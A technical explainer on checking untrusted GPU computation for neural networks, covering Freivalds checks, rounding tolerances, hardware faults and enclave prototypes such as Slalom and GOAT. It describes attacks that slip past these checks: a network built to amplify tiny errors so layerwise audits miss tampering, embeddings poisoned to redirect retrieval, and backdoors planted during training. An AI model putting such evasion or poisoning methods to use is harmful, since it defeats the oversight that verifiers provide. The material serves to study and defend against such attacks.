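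Encoding helps here, unlike for intermediate results in general, because matrix multiplication is linear: multiplying by the encoded weights gives the encoded version of the correct answer. The difference between that and the encoded claim is the encoded error, which the code spreads over at least a fraction δ of all positions. For a field F with |F| elements, the chance of a miss is at most

(1 − δ)^t + 1/(|F| − 1).

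The first term is the chance that the sparse vector selects none of the affected positions, and the second is the chance that it selects some but their contributions cancel. If δ were 0.2 and t were 100, the total with 31-bit numbers would be below one in a billion.

For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the client's share of the work took 7.27 milliseconds, including hiding its input from the server. Doing the multiplication itself would have taken 135.12 milliseconds. However, the encoded weights take up more space than the originals, and Merbaum and colleagues describe the client's storage as a key bottleneck.

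### Real numbers and rounding

Neural networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Rounding makes A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when the accelerator has computed C as instructed, so an exact comparison would reject correct work.

A common solution, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), is to multiply integers modulo a large prime. The comparison is then exact and the 1/|S| bound holds. The accelerator must also run the model in this form, which means first rounding the model's weights and activations to integers. The loss of accuracy can be small. Merbaum and colleagues measured perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts text, and found that it changed by at most 0.04 per cent for two Qwen models and 0.2 per cent for Llama 4.

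The check cannot always use integer arithmetic. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a system in which the GPU also computes exponentials, whose floating-point results feed into the next matrix product. The system uses a version of the check that Ji and colleagues designed for real numbers, in which each entry of r comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

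In exact arithmetic, this Gaussian variant detects a wrong product with probability 1. It misses an error only if Dr = 0, which requires r to lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. A normally distributed vector has probability zero of landing in such a subspace.

With rounding, the check has to accept any mismatch up to a tolerance ε. Each entry of Dr is a sum of normally distributed numbers, so it is itself normally distributed with mean 0. Its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in that row. Let σ be the largest of these standard deviations. Ji and colleagues show that the chance of a miss is at most

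2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a single wrong entry, σ is simply the size of the error. An error 100 times the tolerance escapes at most 0.8 per cent of the time, one ten times the tolerance at most 8 per cent, and one equal to the tolerance up to 68 per cent. Repetition helps here as well: three independent vectors reduce the 8 per cent to 0.05 per cent.

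The tolerance therefore determines what the check can catch. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) sets it at three times the largest mismatch seen in correct runs on the same chip, with the same number format and matrix size. This tolerance was tight enough to flag a product computed with 8-bit numbers when the verifier expected higher precision.

Rounding errors from an honest accelerator also accumulate in the projection. If the entries of a row have independent rounding errors of typical size u, the mismatch in that row has a typical size of u√n, or 64u at n = 4,096. The tolerance has to be larger than that, so the whole-product check can miss small errors in a few entries. A single entry that is wrong by 50u would usually pass, although a spot-check that happened to recompute that entry would expose the error.

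### What the check does not cover

The trusted processor needs all of A, B and C, or a projection of the weights that it computed earlier. At two bytes per number, three 4,096 × 4,096 matrices take up about 100 megabytes, whereas recomputing one entry requires only a row and a column. Lim and Yong point out that if the weights are secret, an auditor who has only a commitment to them cannot multiply them by a random vector. The auditor needs the weights themselves or a proof from the operator.

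The check also works only for linear steps, because it relies on (AB)r equaling A(Br). No such shortcut exists for the simple operations between the matrix products. The trusted processor must recompute or spot-check these, because someone who could alter them freely could still change the network's answer.

### Testing only some of the products

A trusted processor that cannot keep up with every product can pick some at random and run a Freivalds check on each. Detection then depends on two random choices: the sample has to include a false product, and the random vector has to expose it. If a fraction f of the products are false and the check uses k vectors with entries from S, each randomly chosen product reveals an error with probability at least f × (1 − 1/|S|^k). For s products, the detection probability is about

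p = 1 − (1 − f × (1 − 1/|S|^k))^s,

or higher.

If 1 per cent of the products are false, 299 perfect checks give 95 per cent detection, as before. With one vector of zeros and ones per product, 299 checks give

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)^299 = 77.7 per cent.

Checking 299 products with two such vectors each raises the chance of detection to 89.5 per cent. The processor would do better to check 598 products with one vector each, which takes the same effort and gives 95 per cent. With random 31-bit numbers, a second vector adds almost nothing because one already catches almost every wrong product, so checking 299 products with one vector each is enough to reach 95 per cent.

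Better vectors don't help catch a false product that the processor never tests. To be confident of catching a single false product among 10,000, the processor has to test nearly all of them. This is feasible if it can do roughly a thousandth of the accelerator's arithmetic and read the matrices fast enough.

An attacker may also try many times. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) bounds this risk by adding up each check's chance of missing a false product. If each run of a model has 10,000 products and the processor tests them all, a million runs require ten billion checks. With one vector of 31-bit numbers per check, an attacker who cheated every time could expect about five false products to pass. With two vectors per check, the chance that any pass is about two in a billion.

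## Measurements of honest chips: rounding differences and hardware faults

Two honest chips can return different numbers for the same calculation, either because they round differently or because one of them is defective. A verifier has to allow for rounding differences without letting attackers cheat, and it must not treat every hardware fault as cheating.

### Why honest chips disagree

Floating-point hardware rounds many of the sums it computes, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. Adding the first two numbers gives 0, and adding the third gives 1. Adding the last two first should give −65,503, but FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the sum rounds to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0 instead of 1.

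Each entry of a large matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, and a GPU splits the additions among many circuits. The order of the additions can change with the software, the chip, or the batch size, which is the number of inputs the GPU handles together. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) measured the effect of batch size on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Changing the batch size shifted individual values by about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU. The shift was as large as 0.03 with one 8-bit method, which sets its rounding scale from the whole batch.

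Even a single GPU can give different results when it repeats a computation. Lim and Yong repeated language-model runs on a GPU with the same model and input, and four of the 20 repeats produced different text from the first run. A tiny numerical difference can change the text when two candidate words have nearly equal scores.

Performing operations in a fixed order can remove rounding differences between chips of the same type. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) used a compiler that fixes the order, and their 15 healthy servers all returned identical results. A fixed order is not enough when the trusted processor is a different kind of chip, because the two may round at different points in the calculation.

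### Imitating a GPU's arithmetic

The verifier can either accept small differences or make the recomputation exact, so that any difference counts as a mismatch. Some prototypes make it exact by converting the model to integer arithmetic. Badash and colleagues, at Pearl Research Labs and Stanford, instead kept the GPU's arithmetic and wrote a program that reproduces it, including the rounding, on an ordinary processor.

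The team studied Tensor Cores, the circuits in Nvidia GPUs that multiply small blocks of numbers, in three generations of chips: Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace. They covered the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 (which has a wider range than FP16 but fewer digits) and the 8-bit format FP8. Nvidia documents only part of how Tensor Cores add, so the team worked out the rest by feeding them specially chosen numbers.

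To find the order of addition, they set some terms to very large values that sum to zero and the rest to very small values. The small values remain in the result if the circuit adds the large terms together first, but rounding removes any small value added to a large one that hasn't yet been cancelled. Trying every possible group of terms showed that Ampere chips add the running total and the first eight products together, then add the next eight. Hopper chips add the running total and all 16 products in one step.

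Another test measured how many digits the circuit keeps while adding. It summed 1, −1 and a small power of two, then repeated the sum with smaller powers until the power disappeared from the answer. Ampere keeps 24 binary digits and Hopper keeps 25. Further tests showed that both cut off the excess digits rather than rounding to the nearest number.

The resulting program matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. By the Rule of Three, this result is still consistent with a failure rate of about 3 in 100,000. The exact matches on 4,096 × 4,096 products are stronger evidence, because each of those products contains almost 17 million such block multiplications.

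On a four-term sum whose correct value is 0.002, an Ampere chip (the A100) returned 0.0020 and a Lovelace chip (the L40S) returned 0. This difference is hard to explain because Badash and colleagues also report that the two generations add in the same way.

Reproducing a full 4,096 × 4,096 product on an Apple M4 Pro processor took between 41 and 53 seconds, depending on the number format and the chip being reproduced. That is far too slow for checking everything, but a spot-check needs only a few entries. The FP16 product for Ampere took 50.8 seconds for 16.8 million entries, or about 3 microseconds per entry. If the time is proportional to the number of entries, checking 299 would take about a millisecond.

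The method has so far reproduced only matrix products, not a whole model. The verifier must know which GPU did the work, and the software must add the blocks in a known order. Operations such as attention, which language models use to relate the words of a text to one another, would need more reverse engineering. Even with exact imitation, a floating-point Freivalds check still needs a tolerance because its two sides round differently.

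### What a tolerance gives away

*Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) shows how much room a tolerance can leave for an attacker. The study used a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, with a Hailo-8L accelerator. The system answers questions from a collection of documents by turning each question into an embedding and finding the document whose embedding points in the most similar direction. Documents arrive with their embeddings already computed, so an attacker who controls those embeddings can make the system retrieve the wrong document. The device can guard against this by recomputing each embedding from the text and comparing it with the one supplied.

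The accelerator uses 8-bit arithmetic, while the supplied embeddings come from 32-bit arithmetic. For honest documents, the angle between the two embeddings was usually about 24 degrees. Search results were only slightly worse, with the right document among the top three for 85 per cent of questions, compared with 87 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. But a check that accepts 99.9 per cent of honest embeddings must allow an angle of about 38 degrees.

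An attacker can use that whole allowance in the most damaging direction. Suppose the correct document lies 40 degrees from the question and its nearest competitor lies 45 degrees away. The attacker can make the competitor rank first by turning its embedding slightly more than 5 degrees toward the question. A question is open to attack if the gap between the two documents' angles from it is smaller than the angle the check allows. Across five document collections and two embedding models, the median gap was only 2.1 to 7.4 degrees.

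The table gives the share of SQuAD questions open to attack for BGE-M3 and MiniLM. It includes only questions for which the honest system ranks the correct document first.

| Allowed angle | Where the allowance comes from | BGE-M3 | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04° | 32-bit rounding on two types of processor | 0.49% | 0.24% |
| 2.56° | Cosine similarity of 0.999 | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 8.11° | Cosine similarity of 0.99 | 74.9% | 54.7% |
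| 25.3° | 8-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor | 100% | 98.4% |
| 38° | 8-bit arithmetic on the Hailo accelerator | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume the attacker knows the question. An attacker who knew only other questions about the same passage could still redirect 81 per cent of BGE-M3 searches and 44 per cent of MiniLM searches at 25.3 degrees. In a test of the whole system, the attacker used the 38-degree allowance to insert a note saying the requested information was unavailable. The share of correct answers fell from 75 to 35 per cent.

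The same accelerator returned identical embeddings for 256 passages in five repetitions, at three batch sizes and after a restart, so the device could compare its results exactly with a reference it had computed earlier. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis did not test whether a second Hailo chip would produce the same bits. Different chips would have to match for a publisher to supply a reference for other people's devices.

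For stored embeddings, the verifier can also choose an option between the two, which is to round its own result to a coarse grid and compare the rounded values. Tiny differences rarely move a number into a different cell. In Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's tests with 8 bits per value, about 99 per cent of MiniLM embeddings matched exactly between a GPU and an ordinary processor. If a value lies close to the edge of a cell, the verifier accepts either neighbour but stores its own version, so the attacker gains nothing from the choice. Substituting the verifier's version is harder with a neural network's intermediate results, because the accelerator has usually used its own version in the next layer by the time of the check.

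### How small errors add up across layers

A spot-check recomputes each layer from its recorded input, so every layer can be slightly wrong and still pass. How far the final output can drift depends on how strongly later layers amplify the errors. Suppose that each layer may add an error of up to δ and multiplies any error in its input by at most α. The error e after layer i then satisfies

e_i ≤ δ + α × e_{i−1}.

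*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves a general version of this bound, with different values for each layer. With 20 layers and δ = 0.001, the bound on the final error is 0.02 if α is 1, but about 1,049 if α is 2, which is too large to provide any protection.

Errors from honest computation usually stay far below the worst case. *NanoZK* (2026) replaced some operations in a 12-layer language model with approximations. The typical error in the output was 0.00005 with one layer approximated and 0.00014 with all 12, so it grew less than threefold.

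Deliberate errors within the tolerance, however, can push the output of some networks to any value in its normal range, as Zamir (2026) proves in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*. For any network of the common type that replaces negative values with zero, Zamir constructs a second network that has this weakness but gives exactly the same answers when run honestly.

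The construction adds a few extra channels to the network. In an honest run they stay at zero and have no effect. Each middle layer doubles whatever is in them, and the last layer adds the result to the network's scores. To cheat, the operator writes a tiny number into one of these channels after the first layer and computes everything else correctly.

Suppose the network has 20 layers, its scores lie between −20 and 20, and the check tolerates errors of 0.001. An error of 0.001 in the first layer doubles 18 times and reaches about 262. The last layer multiplies it by about 0.15, which adds 40 to a score, enough to move it from the bottom of the range to the top. A second set of channels lowers scores in the same way. The first layer passes the check because its error is within the tolerance, and the others pass because they contain no new error. Checking every layer instead of a sample would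 therefore still miss the attack.

The attacker has to design the network, so the result does not show that an ordinary model is this fragile. But Zamir warns against assuming that a model has not been tampered with because it passed an audit, since audits today mostly test what a model does rather than how its weights are arranged. The altered network would pass any test of its behavior. Exact comparison prevents the attack because it accepts only one set of intermediate results for each input. Lim and Yong acknowledge a related gap in their system, whose proofs allow some variation in one type of operation. They have not established how much that variation could change the final text.

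### Faults that raise no alarm

Silent data corruption occurs when a defective chip returns a wrong value without reporting an error. Common causes are manufacturing defects and wear, and some faults appear only at certain temperatures or under heavy load. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for random bit flips. Alibaba reported 361 defective parts per million, or about one in 2,800, according to Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors*.

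Large training runs encounter such faults regularly. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs and attributed six interruptions over 54 days to silent corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts this at 1.4 per cent of the run's unexpected interruptions. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Both figures can include only the faults that somebody noticed.

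Ma and colleagues studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy server, trained the same model on both and compared the results after every major step. They then overwrote the faulty values with the correct ones, so that earlier errors would not affect later measurements. In one part of the calculation, 2.9 per cent of values were wrong on the worst server, about 15 in a million on another, and fewer than one in ten billion on a third. Six of the 15 servers made no errors in that part. The errors came in bursts, separated by long periods without any.

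To see what wrong values hardware faults produce, Tung and colleagues simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates and forced individual connections to stay at 0 or 1. This took more than three million hours of simulator time. Of about 600 million corrupted values, 51 per cent had become zero. Only 1 per cent were infinities or "not a number" codes, which software can easily spot. The remaining 48 per cent looked like ordinary numbers.

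In simulations, faults in a GPU's control circuits often corrupted 20 to 75 per cent of the output from one of its processing units, so checking a few random entries would almost certainly find them. Faults in the arithmetic circuits usually affected far fewer values. The wrong values also tended to recur at regular intervals in memory, such as every 16th position. A verifier that checked every 16th entry might therefore miss all of them, a problem that random sampling would avoid.

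### Checksums inside the accelerator

Running every calculation twice would expose most of these faults but doubles the computation. Chip designers have a method that needs less computation, called algorithm-based fault tolerance, which uses the row and column sums of the Huang–Abraham scheme. Bal, Mummidi and colleagues explain this method in *A Novel Fault-Tolerant Architecture for Tiled Matrix Multiplication* and build a version of it into the multiplying circuit.

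In the earlier example, A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The column sums of A are (4, 6), and multiplying them by B gives (62, 72), which should equal the column sums of the product. If the chip returns 51 instead of 50 in the bottom right corner, the second column adds up to 73 instead of 72, which exposes the error. The same test on the rows gives 94 instead of 93 in the second row, so the two tests together locate the wrong entry.

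Bal and colleagues' circuits use only the column test and add less than 2 per cent to the chip area. In simulations with 8-bit integers, the circuits caught every error in 1,000 faulty multiplications and raised no false alarms in the error-free runs.

Attention is harder to protect because it has a nonlinear step, softmax, between two matrix products. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the second product uses those weights to average the rows of a matrix V. Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, propose Flash-ABFT, which needs only one checksum for the whole operation. It adds up each row of V and averages these sums with the same weights. The result should equal the sum of the attention output.

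Flash-ABFT adds 5.3 per cent to hardware area and less than 1.9 per cent to energy use. When Titopoulos and colleagues flipped single bits at random, the method caught 97 to 99 per cent of the faults and missed at most 0.5 per cent. In the remaining 0.6 to 2.7 per cent, the fault hit the checking circuit and made a correct output look wrong. The equation holds for any set of weights, so the method cannot detect an error in the weights that affects both sides equally.

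These circuits are part of the accelerator, so they do not protect against a manufacturer who sabotages it. They help a verifier only indirectly, because an honest operator whose chips detect their own faults will fail fewer spot-checks.

### False accusations per million checks

A verifier that treats every mismatch as a lie will sometimes accuse an operator whose chip is merely defective. Suppose that a fraction q of the devices are defective and that a check on a defective device finds a wrong value with probability r. If the verifier spreads N checks evenly over all the devices, the expected number of false accusations is

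N × q × r.

Meta's figure suggests q = 0.001. For r, Ma and colleagues' 15 servers give an average of 0.00225 in the forward pass through attention. A million checks of single entries would then produce

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.00225 ≈ 2.2 false accusations.

The two worst servers account for nearly all of this rate. Without them, it would be about 0.002 per million. With all servers included, if each workload runs on one server and the verifier checks 299 of its entries, about one honest workload in 8,500 would fail the check.

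Checks that cover more entries find more faults. If the verifier tests whole 4,096 × 4,096 products instead, a server that gets 15 values in a million wrong will produce about 260 wrong entries per product, and nearly every test of its work may fail. At the same servers' error rates, a million such tests would produce at most about 340 false accusations. The number would be lower if the errors cluster in a few products or if some are small enough to fall within the tolerance.

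Rounding differences can cause far more false accusations than hardware faults. The 38-degree tolerance in the edge-chip study rejects one honest result in a thousand. Widening it would reduce that rate but let an attacker make even larger changes without being detected. An exact comparison avoids this trade-off if the calculation is reproducible, because only hardware faults can then cause an honest chip to fail the check.

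### Telling a defect from a lie

Before accusing anyone over a mismatch, the verifier should confirm that both sides used the same model, software and firmware, because a difference in any of them can change the results. If all three are the same, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend investigating the mismatch and never resolving it by applying a tolerance.

The next step is to repeat the calculation with the same inputs on the suspect chip and on others of the same type. If the suspect chip keeps returning wrong values while the others' results match the trusted processor's, the chip is at fault. That would explain the false record even if the operator did not lie. It would not show whether the fault is an accident or a hardware Trojan, or whether the operator knew about it and kept the chip as an excuse.

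If the suspect chip gives the right answer when it repeats the calculation, the original error could still have been either a temporary fault or deliberate falsification. Repeating a calculation will not reproduce a bit flip caused by a cosmic ray. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of how permanent defects affect training, emphasises that these defects can also cause errors intermittently. A defect that shows up in one run in 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden through 100 repeats.

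Standard diagnostic tests also do not settle whether a wrong result came from a faulty chip or a dishonest operator. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues studied defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that hardware faults often look like software problems. The usual stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs, so a chip passing them is only weak evidence that its operator lied.

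The pattern of wrong values may help distinguish a hardware fault from cheating. A block of zeros, or errors at every 16th position, would fit the hardware faults that Tung and colleagues simulated, while a record full of plausible values from a smaller model would not. But an operator who has read the same research could imitate the pattern of a real fault.

During training, it may be possible to repair the damage without knowing its cause. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, watched for suspicious updates to a model and recomputed the latest training step when they found one. This limited the harm in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. If the fault recurs, the step has to be recomputed on a different chip.

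The rate of mismatches over many checks is more informative than any single mismatch. An operator who fakes 1 per cent of its results would cause about 10,000 mismatches per million entry checks, compared with about two from ordinary defects. Bad luck could not plausibly explain that many, but one very faulty server could produce a similar number, so the verifier also has to look at how the mismatches are spread across machines. A saboteur who alters a single value leaves no such pattern, and even if a check finds the change, the operator can blame a temporary hardware fault.

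## Experiments with a secure enclave checking a GPU

Two early prototypes put the trusted processor in the same computer as the accelerator. Both used Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which create enclaves inside an ordinary processor. In Slalom (2018), an enclave checks every matrix product that a GPU computes while a neural network classifies images. In GOAT (2020), an enclave re-runs randomly chosen steps while a GPU trains a network.

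### One layer in Slalom

Tramèr and Boneh first convert the network to integers so that the enclave and the GPU can agree exactly and the check needs no tolerance. They multiply every weight and input by 256 and round to the nearest whole number. For example, a weight of 0.3712 becomes 95 and an input of 1.25 becomes 320. Their product is 30,400, which must be divided by 256 and rounded to 119 before the next layer can use it. This represents 119/256 = 0.4648, compared with the true product of 0.4640.

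All values stay below 2^24, or about 16.8 million. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every integer up to that size, so the GPU can use its usual fast arithmetic without rounding errors. The conversion to integers lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, VGG16's accuracy fell from 71.0 to 70.6 per cent.

Each layer then takes four steps:

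1. The enclave sends the layer's input, x, to the GPU.
2. The GPU computes y = xW and returns y.
3. The enclave runs a Freivalds check with its stored secret vector s, comparing y · s with x · (Ws).
4. If the two numbers match, the enclave applies the simple operation σ to y, which gives the next layer's input. If they differ, it stops.

The enclave repeats the check with a second vector. The entries of both vectors lie between −2^19 and 2^19, so a wrong product passes both checks less than once in a trillion tries. A single vector whose entries had twice as many bits would give the same protection, but the multiplications would produce numbers too large for the processor's 64-bit floating-point arithmetic to represent exactly. For a network with 50 layers, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is below one in 22 billion.

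Slalom checks every layer and randomly samples only the vectors used in the checks. It is therefore almost certain to catch even a single false entry, and its chance of detecting an error hardly depends on how many results are false. However, the enclave has to handle the input and output of every layer. For VGG16, it exchanges more than 50 megabytes with the GPU per image, which Tramèr and Boneh note would be prohibitive if the enclave and the GPU were not in the same machine.

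### How much faster Slalom was

The test machine had an Intel Core i7-6700 desktop processor and an Nvidia TITAN XP GPU. The table shows how many times more images per second Slalom processed than an enclave running the whole network.

| Network | Checking only | Checking and hiding the input |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 | 10.7 |
| ResNet, five sizes | 6.6–14.4 | 4.4–9.0 |
| MobileNet, modified | 6.4 | 4.1 |
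| MobileNet, standard | 3.6 | not given |

Tramèr and Boneh summarise these results as 6 to 20 times the throughput with checking alone and 4 to 11 times with privacy added. These ranges exclude the standard MobileNet, a network designed for phones. It does much less arithmetic per layer than the other networks, so handing that work to the GPU saves less. The modified MobileNet drops the simple operation between some pairs of linear steps, so the enclave can verify each pair with a single check.

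Memory also affected the results. The enclave had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, while VGG16's weights take up 550 megabytes. When an enclave runs out of space, it has to encrypt data and move it out, which is slow. With the products Ws computed in advance, Slalom needed only 36 megabytes for VGG16. Memory explains only part of the gain, because on the same processor without enclave protection, checking VGG16 was still 19.5 times faster than computing it.

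An unchecked GPU is much faster than either Slalom or the enclave alone. It ran MobileNet at 900 images per second, compared with 16 for the enclave alone and about 58 for Slalom, a 3.6-fold speed-up over the enclave. The GPU's work took up at most 10 per cent of Slalom's running time, so a faster enclave or fewer checks would have helped much more than a faster GPU.

The privacy figures are less convincing than those for checking alone. To hide x, the enclave adds a random vector r and sends x + r. The GPU returns xW + rW, and the enclave subtracts rW, which it has computed in advance. Each r can be used only once. *Slalom at the Carnival* (Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues, 2024) points out that computing rW takes the enclave as much work as computing the layer. Once this preparation is included, hiding the input takes longer than running the whole network in the enclave. The prototype did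 the preparation outside the enclave, which is insecure, and the published speed-ups don't include the preparation time.

Bruhns and colleagues propose having the GPU multiply a public set of random vectors by W. The enclave secretly chooses some of these vectors and adds them up to make r, then adds up the matching products to get rW. They estimate this makes the preparation 2.2 to 11 times faster. The results for checking alone do not have this problem, because the enclave can reuse s and Ws for many inputs.

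### GOAT: re-running random training steps

Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem. The weights change at every step, so a stored Ws soon goes out of date, and their size varies too much for a fixed conversion to integers to work well. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) instead checks only some of the steps.

In each training step, the GPU processes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, g, which has one number for each weight and shows how changing that weight would affect the model's errors. The new weights are

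W − ηg,

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Training on a large set of images can take more than a million steps.

In GOAT, the enclave chooses each batch and supplies the random numbers that the GPU needs, so the operator cannot choose them to its own advantage. The GPU returns the gradient, and the enclave updates the weights itself and saves a copy with a cryptographic tag that would reveal tampering. It then decides at random whether to check the step. To check it, the enclave loads the weights from before the step, recreates the batch, computes the gradient again and compares it with the GPU's, while training continues. At the end, the enclave signs the model only if it has found no false step, so a late check is still useful as long as nobody uses the model before it is signed.

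The detection analysis is the sample-size formula from earlier, rearranged to give the share of steps to check. If the enclave checks each step with probability v and b steps are false, the detection probability is

1 − (1 − v)^b.

*GINN* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2022), a revised version of the same work, gives the example of 70 false steps in a million. Checking 10 per cent of the steps catches at least one false step more than 99.9 per cent of the time. In a shorter run with a similar share of false steps, five in 100,000, checking at the same rate would catch at least one only 41 per cent of the time.

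The enclave can work faster by testing the matrix products with Freivalds checks instead of recomputing them. This made checking about 2.2 times faster for VGG networks but only about 1.2 times faster for ResNets. The paper's formula for this combination slightly understates the chance of missing a false result, because it applies only if an attacker has to fool the check on every product in a step, and falsifying one product may be enough. With large random numbers, that chance is tiny either way.

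Asvadishirehjini and colleagues report that GOAT is 2 to 20 times faster than training entirely in the enclave. They calculated the upper figure rather than timing a complete training run. Checking only a tenth of the steps gives a factor of 10, and faster checks give another factor of 2.2. The GPU trained ResNet34, a network with 21 million weights, at about 60 images per second, while the enclave could check only 1.8 images per second. The enclave could therefore keep up only by checking no more than about 3 per cent of the steps.

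### Limiting what an unchecked step can change

Without a further safeguard, an attacker can replace the entire model by falsifying one step. To make the final weights W*, it reports the gradient (W − W*)/η in the last step, and the update turns W into W*. If the enclave checks 5 per cent of the steps, this attack succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

GOAT's safeguard is gradient clipping, which engineers already used to keep training stable. The enclave cuts every number in the gradient down to a range from −c to c before updating the weights. A single step can then move a weight by at most ηc, so moving it by a distance d takes at least

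d/(ηc)

false steps. In GOAT's tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, η started at 0.1 and c was 0.0005. At those values a step can move a weight by at most 0.00005, and moving it by 0.01 takes at least 200 steps. With 5 per cent of steps checked, an attacker would get away with 200 false steps about once in 28,000 attempts.

The bound is exact only for the simplest form of training. The CIFAR-10 tests used momentum, which carries part of each gradient into later steps, so a false gradient can do somewhat more damage. Other tests used Adam, which rescales the gradients after clipping, so the learning rate is the main limit on the damage.

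Random checks can miss a single false result. Clipping partly addresses this by limiting what one false step can achieve. Each false step is still as hard to find, but an attacker who needs hundreds of them will probably be caught. Error-correcting codes protect stored files in a similar way. Clipping suits training, because a trained model is the sum of many small updates, but not a model answering a question, where one wrong value in the last layer can change the answer.

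### The attacks tested and the cost of clipping

The tests used backdoors, which make a model misclassify any image that contains a certain trigger. The attacker added the trigger to some images in a batch, gave them a false label, and continued until the backdoor worked. If the backdoor later weakened, the attacker started again. The team tried six triggers, including coloured patterns and photo filters, on handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They varied when the attack began and how many images it altered.

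Of more than 600 attacks, 267 produced a backdoor that worked at least 85 per cent of the time and left the model accurate on normal images. To catch these with 99.9 per cent probability, the enclave would have to check up to roughly 4 per cent of the steps for digits, 6 per cent for traffic signs and 20 per cent for CIFAR-10. Attacks that spread the false steps randomly over the training run did not work.

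The 2022 paper added a test on ImageNet, in which the team retrained about half of ResNet34's weights. The attacker tried to make the model misclassify images from 10 or 50 of the 1,000 categories.

| Clipping limit c | Categories attacked | False steps needed | Steps to check for 99.9% detection | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 2 | 10 | 280 | 2.4% | 71% |
| 5 or 2 | 50 | 181 | 3.8% | 71% |
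| 0.0005 | 10 | 2,540 | 0.27% | 57% |
| 0.0005 | 50 | 1,380 | 0.5% | 57% |

These results probably overstate the protection. The attacker in the tests altered images and let the GPU compute the gradients correctly from them. Someone who controls the GPU can report any numbers, including the largest allowed value for every weight, in whichever direction most helps the attack. That attack could need far fewer steps, and the papers include no test of it.

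The looser limits may give almost no protection against it. The learning rate was 0.05 when the ImageNet attack began. If the limit applies to each number in the gradient separately, as the papers' description suggests, c = 5 allows a weight to move by 0.25 in one step. That is much larger than a typical weight in such a network, so a single false step could still replace most of the model. It would also explain why limits of 5 and 2 gave identical results, because neither would have restricted the attacker.

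A limit of 0.0005 restricts the attacker, but it made training much less effective on ImageNet. Without any attack, the model reached about 61 per cent accuracy, compared with 72 per cent under a loose limit. On CIFAR-10, the same strict limit made little difference if the learning rate was high enough. The team trained 30 models to test this and concluded that the learning rate mattered much more than clipping. For a large model, the verifier would have to test whether any limit is both strict enough to stop an attacker and loose enough for the model to learn.

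### From image networks to language models

Slalom's division of labour works poorly for the attention layers of language models. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, each attention unit produces a table of 6,000 × 6,000 scores, and every layer has many such units. Slalom computes the softmax of each table in the enclave, so the GPU must send all 36 million scores there and wait for the result.

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* measured the effect on four models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The test machine had an Nvidia H20 GPU and an enclave with 128 gigabytes of memory, based on Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protect a whole virtual machine. For attention alone, Slalom's method could be slower than doing everything in the enclave. When the models wrote 10,000 tokens, all four ran slower overall with Slalom's method than they did entirely in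 the enclave.

The paper's own system, VeriAttn, leaves softmax's exponentials to the GPU and has the enclave check them. If the GPU has correctly computed y_i = e^(s_i) for each score s_i, then for any whole numbers a_i,

log(y_1^(a_1) × y_2^(a_2) × …) = a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2 + …

For instance, with scores of 1 and 2, and with a_1 = 3 and a_2 = 1, both sides equal 5. The enclave keeps each a_i secret so an attacker cannot choose errors that cancel out. It can calculate the right-hand side from the inputs to the attention unit without computing every score, and the left-hand side takes one logarithm per row instead of thousands of exponentials. For a 6,000-token prompt, this check took 0.12 seconds, compared with 2.34 seconds for recomputing the exponentials in the enclave.

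VeriAttn produced the first word of its answer to a 6,000-token prompt 3.1 to 5.2 times faster than the enclave alone. For 10,000-token outputs, it was 2.2 to 3.2 times faster per token. These gains are smaller than most of Slalom's, partly because newer enclaves have more memory. VeriAttn's advantage over Slalom's method was larger for long outputs, at 3.9 to 5.4 times, but the GPU in that test could store attention data for only 2,000 tokens. Slalom's method therefore had to keep moving data back and forth, which it would do less often on a GPU with more memory.

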